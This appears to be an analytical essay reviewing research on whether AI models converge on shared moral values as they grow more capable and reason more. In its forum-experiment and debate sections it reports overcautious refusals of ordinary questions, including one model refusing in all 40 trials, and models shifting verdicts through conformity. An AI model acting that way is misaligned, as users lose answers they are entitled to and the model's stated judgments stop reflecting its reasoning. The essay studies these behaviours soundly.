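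Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. When Shi, Han and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement about which inputs are related from agreement about how far apart they are. The evidence is better for the first kind. Similarly, two maps of a city could put the same shops next to each other and still disagree about the city's shape. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation rather than knowledge of a shared reality.

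### From facts to values

If the hypothesis is right, capable models should represent human values in similar ways, because what people value is part of the world. They should all learn, for instance, that most people disapprove of theft. But a model can represent a value without holding it. Two candidates may understand equally well what voters want, and one may use that knowledge to serve them while the other deceives them.

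Huh and colleagues predict that as models grow, their biases will reflect the biases in the data more accurately. If the same holds for values, capable models would agree with whatever the text favors, whether or not it is right. The researchers also acknowledge that some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to put into a picture, so we can't learn whether models converge on them by comparing text with images. They note that developers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could make models alike even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

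A moral realist who identifies moral facts with natural facts can still use the hypothesis, because an accurate model of the world should include those facts. To test this, researchers could remove moral judgements from the training text but keep the descriptions of how people and animals live. If models from separate projects still reached similar moral conclusions, shared human opinion would be a poor explanation of their agreement.

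Even models that represent a situation alike may treat it differently. Usama compared models' internal representations on reasoning problems and found an average similarity of 0.875 in the layers before a decision began to form, but only 0.274 in the layers after that point. For questions about science, common sense and misconceptions, the models were also more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved. The pattern was reversed only in mathematics, perhaps because few methods lead to the right answer.

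Usama found that untrained networks with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), so much of the similarity between models may come from how engineers build them. Gröger and colleagues showed that this measure of similarity is inflated in wide models, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Usama also didn't test the networks on moral problems.

### Retraining a model's values

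Experiments so far suggest that it is fairly easy to change a model's values without changing its capability, which should be difficult if capability settled those values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, in which an AI model answered as a varied group of Americans. The retrained model's preferences moved toward the assembly's, including on choices it had not been trained on, and its political bias decreased. Buchanan and Foster gave a small model whatever attitude to risk they chose, and Bhatia and colleagues changed models' stances without lowering their test scores.

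These experiments show that training can produce agreement, but not that it produced all the agreement we see. Developers could train a model to say that 7 + 5 = 13, but that wouldn't show that models agree about arithmetic only because of their training. Arithmetic differs from political opinion, though, because a model with false beliefs about arithmetic would soon fail tests and make mistakes in its work. A model that changes from supporting immigration to being neutral about it can still pass the same exams and write the same software, so nothing in its ordinary work would lead it back to its old opinion.

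A realist could fairly object that those exams measure the wrong thing, since a test of general knowledge might not detect a decline in a model's moral reasoning. But this objection also weakens the case for convergence. If a model can become more capable by every standard measure without becoming a better moral reasoner, rising scores give us little reason to expect its values to improve. The retrained models were also small, and they learned new answers from examples without having to reason about whether the new values were better than the old ones.

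## Does reasoning itself move AI models toward the same values?

Reasoning can make each AI model more consistent without making the models more alike. Suppose a city asks Nadia and Felix what to do with an empty lot. Nadia ranks a park above a library and a library above a parking garage, and Felix ranks them in the reverse order. They disagree about every pair of options, but both are coherent, as is Street's imaginary Caligula, because none of them has preferences that contradict each other.

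Greater coherence can even make two people disagree more often. Suppose Nadia and Felix have opposite preferences on a set of two-option questions, but answer carelessly, so each picks the option they prefer only 60% of the time. They will give the same answer to 48% of the questions. If careful thought raises the 60% to 95%, they will agree on fewer than 10%. If they had the same preferences, the same improvement would raise their agreement from 52% to about 90%. Their values stay the same in either case. To show that reasoning brings models' values together, researchers therefore have to measure the distance between those values as well as the consistency of each model.

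### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested coherence more strictly than Mazeika and colleagues had. For example, someone who would rather have a decent generator than a new bicycle should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. They kept the 100 ladders whose order a second AI model could reliably recover.

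They then had models choose between every rung and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better rung less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model versions met this standard in only 59.5% of cases, ranging from 10% to 80%. Yet when two rungs of one ladder appeared side by side, the models picked the better one 97% of the time. They could tell which rung was better, but their choices often didn't follow that order when each rung was compared with other outcomes.

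Ajayi and colleagues object that the earlier study fitted utilities to a fixed set of choices, which is easy to do. Their ladders provide a harder test by checking whether a preference carries over to new outcomes when the reason for it grows stronger.

They tested six models with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Choices never fall out of order (off, on) | Choices clearly follow the rungs (off, on) |
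|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25%, 58% | 86%, 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54%, 74% | 82%, 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41%, 59% | 77%, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76%, 80% | 64%, 58% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72%, 74% | 90%, 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80%, 71% | 79%, 76% |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better on the main measure than the largest one without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than scale. This is plausible for GPT-5.4, but other models gained little from reasoning, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The researchers also note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

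The main measure also has a weakness. A model that chose the bicycle over every generator, from broken to superb, would pass because its choices would never be out of order. With reasoning, all six models' choices clearly followed the rungs less often (last column). Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models responding less to how good an outcome is, although ignoring the rungs is sometimes sensible, since a cure for cancer is worth more than any generator.

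Reasoning seemed to help least on subjects that divide people. Models with reasoning kept ladders about life and species in order 89% of the time, compared with 68% for models without it. The figures for ladders about personal freedom were 39% and 38%. But there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

### Agreeing with oneself

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of consistency by having each model write examples meant to obey or break a stated principle, such as one about physical safety. The model later judged the same examples without any record of which each was meant to do. Judgments by the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next matched the original aim 98.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the version without reasoning.

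Wu and colleagues caution that this gap does not show that reasoning was the cause, since the two versions are separate models with different post-training. They also examined 200 mismatches from across their experiment and attributed 82% to the model failing to write the intended kind of example. Only 15% came from the model misjudging an example it had written correctly. When a model tries to write a dangerous reply but produces a harmless one, that writing mistake reveals little about its values.

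The same two models also judged 710 difficult cases on which three other leading models had agreed. The reasoning version, whose own verdicts were more consistent with each other, matched the agreed verdict 91.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the version without reasoning.

Developers can also train for consistency directly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers had a model argue about dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables* and rewarded arguments that the model itself judged good. They conclude that this training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment.

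### The same model with reasoning on and off

Madur provides the most direct comparison between models because all five answered the same 100 moral scenarios with and without reasoning. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But reasoning also led a model to dissent on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous. Across all 100 scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to about 91%.

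Even these changes may not be entirely due to reasoning. Madur sorted the scenarios by the models' answers without reasoning. If one stray answer put a scenario in the disputed group, the models would probably agree more on a second try, with or without reasoning, while agreement on a unanimous scenario could only stay the same or fall. The models' verdicts were fairly stable over three tries, so this effect probably explains only part of the pattern.

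Reasoning did not lead the models to one moral theory. DeepSeek labelled 48% of its answers utilitarian, up from 43%. GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and deontological labels slightly more often, and the other three models hardly changed. All five changed their label more often than their verdict.

Reasoning removed some inconsistencies. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, which differed only in details such as a person's race, nationality or occupation. DeepSeek's verdict depended on these details in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning, but in only one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. In such cases, greater coherence could bring models closer together if they already share the principle that such details shouldn't matter.

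Reasoning can also bring a model's answers closer to people's on one question but not on another. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their own health, for example by drinking heavily. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five rated that patient as more responsible when they reasoned, which brought them closer to human ratings. But most models still favored choosing the recipient at random, whereas 68% of people would give the kidney to the other patient. If anything, reasoning strengthened this preference for a random choice.

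Hosseini and colleagues think this reflects a stable commitment to fairness and not just a trained habit of avoiding controversy. The models rated it unfair to favor one patient, and many acknowledged the drinker's responsibility in their reasoning before setting it aside. But training models to treat people equally may also teach them to defend equal treatment when they reason. Reasoning could then increase the models' agreement because they had all learned the same defense. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that added context still swayed models' judgments even when reasoning was on.

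### Models that argue with each other

Models often come to agree when they debate, but not always because of the arguments. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 contested dilemmas from Reddit. In one version, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's explanations. They agreed in the first round in 53% to 66% of the debates, depending on the pair, and within four rounds in 83% to 91%.

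In its debates with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict less than 1% of the time, while Gemini changed its own 41% of the time. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 tended to follow the other model. It and Claude agreed in nearly 90% of first rounds when Claude went first, but in only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. Going first doesn't make an argument better, so much of this agreement probably came from conformity.

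Models that reached a consensus also came to cite more of the same values. One model may have persuaded the other, or the model that gave way may have copied the other's reasons along with its verdict. Showing some models only the verdicts, without the reasons, would help distinguish these explanations. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so newer ones may debate differently.

Discussion can also push models toward one theory, utilitarianism. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help several, all six models tested judged the harm more acceptable in groups than when they answered alone. Human groups shift in the same direction.

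Keshmirian and colleagues measured how far each model moved from its own solo answers, not whether different models ended up closer together. Their results therefore don't establish convergence on utilitarianism, though they resemble it. The shifts varied in size and apparent cause. Some models became less attached to moral rules, while others became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. The models did not shift significantly on dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

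### Giving models different starting values

The easiest way to give models different starting values is to tell each one what kind of person to be. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had three models play about 1,200 characters based on World Values Survey respondents from eight cultural regions. The characters had about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and each kept a summary of its earlier ones.

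More than half of the characters did not express their assigned values even at the start, so the experiment had much less variety than the researchers intended. Only 2% to 7% drifted substantially afterward. This low drift doesn't count against convergence, because the models were following instructions to play a part and could stay in character however good the arguments against the character's values were. A better test would train the values into the models.

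### Two experiments from online forums

In 2026 an independent researcher posted an experiment meant to show that models converge on values once they reason well enough. Five models had to decide whether a mining company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labor. The researcher told them that no law forbade it and asked them to reason from first principles. In 20 trials each, four of the models rejected the plan on moral grounds 50%, 55%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the more capable ones had the higher rates. Threatening to shut a model down if it rejected the plan changed the rates only slightly.

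The fifth model, which the researcher ranked most capable, refused to answer in all 40 of its trials. Its rate is 100% if we count a refusal as a moral objection, but 0% if we count it as a failure to reason to the answer, in which case the trend with capability disappears.

The instructions probably supplied much of the argument as well. Different models described the plan in nearly the same words, as overriding the aliens' preferences, goals and states, which suggests that the phrase came from the prompt. Once a model has listed the aliens' interests, it needs little further reasoning to reach a moral objection. The researcher could have checked this by asking some models to list the company's interests first.

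The experiment also had no version without reasoning, and one person classified all the answers. With only 20 trials per model, even the gap between 50% and 80% would arise by chance about one time in ten. An alien setting also doesn't remove the influence of training, since any model trained on text about human slavery can detect the resemblance. The researcher acknowledged several of these problems and called the results inconclusive.

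The other experiment, *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* (2025), asked 22 models from five companies how much they would want to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as "honest" or "deceptive". The author also scored how well each trait fitted an aligned AI, meaning roughly one that is safe and does what people intend. The correlation between a model's answers and these scores was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1. The author concluded that good values are a target developers aim for, not something models find on their own.

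Reasoning raised Grok 4.1's correlation to 0.19 and Grok 4's from 0.27 to 0.34. Both moved toward the other companies' models but stayed well below 0.51, the lowest correlation outside the Grok family. Two models from one company are too few to support a general claim about reasoning.

The scores depend heavily on the author's choices. "Obedient" and "submissive" counted as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, so a model that preferred to be honest and independent lost points for independence. Models may also respond to how pleasant a word sounds. After the author corrected for this, the correlations for all six Grok versions became negative, and the other models' fell by 31% to 77%. Refusals also distorted some results, because some OpenAI models refused to answer whether they wanted to be "less Chinese" but answered the same question about being "less American".

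The author wrote that similar preferences across companies would have supported the idea that models are drawn to good values, but this support would have been weak because the companies train on overlapping text and mostly want similar assistants. The differences are more informative because they show that highly capable models can still give very different answers about what they want to become. They don't show what would happen if all 22 models reasoned for longer.

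### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with many copies of one capable base model and train them in four groups on different moral writings. One group might learn to put duties to family and elders first, another to count everyone's welfare equally, and a third to put individual liberty first. The fourth could learn an invented code that no society has followed. All four would receive the same factual information and training in mathematics and science. The researchers would check that the groups scored equally on tests unrelated to morality, and that the models' choices, as well as their statements, reflected the values they had been taught.

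The models would then face dilemmas that none of the writings discuss. They would answer each one twice quickly, to measure how noisy their answers are, and then once after reasoning at length. The instructions would not suggest what to consider, and the researchers would report refusals separately. Later, some copies would read the other groups' arguments with the verdicts removed, and others would read only the verdicts.

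A test for convergence should compare agreement within groups with agreement across them. Reasoning could make the models more coherent without bringing the groups together, for example by raising agreement within groups from 80% to 95% while leaving agreement across groups at 50%. If agreement across groups rose from 50% to 90%, the groups would have converged.

| Result | What it would suggest |
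|---|---|
| All groups move to the same answers, and more capable models end up closer | Reasoning can lead to shared values from different starting points |
| Each group becomes more consistent but stays as far from the others | Reasoning puts a model's existing values in order |
| The groups move further apart | Reasoning draws out the consequences of different principles |
| The groups agree about means but not about ends | Models converge only where they already share premises |
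| Reading verdicts works as well as reading arguments | The models are conforming |
| Some groups come together and others don't | Convergence depends on where a model starts |

Even if all four groups converged, long reasoning might only have brought them back to opinions that their shared base model absorbed from its pretraining text, before the moral training. To check this, the researchers could compare the groups' answers with the base model's leanings. If the groups agreed on a view that the base model had not favored and that people rarely defend in writing, shared text would be a poor explanation.

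If the groups stayed apart, someone who expects convergence could reply that the models were not yet capable enough. The researchers could test that reply by repeating the experiment with a series of stronger base models. If the reply is right, the gap between the groups after reasoning should shrink as the models get stronger. If the gap stayed the same while the models became much better at mathematics and science, someone defending the reply would need a different measure of good reasoning, chosen before anyone saw the models' moral conclusions.
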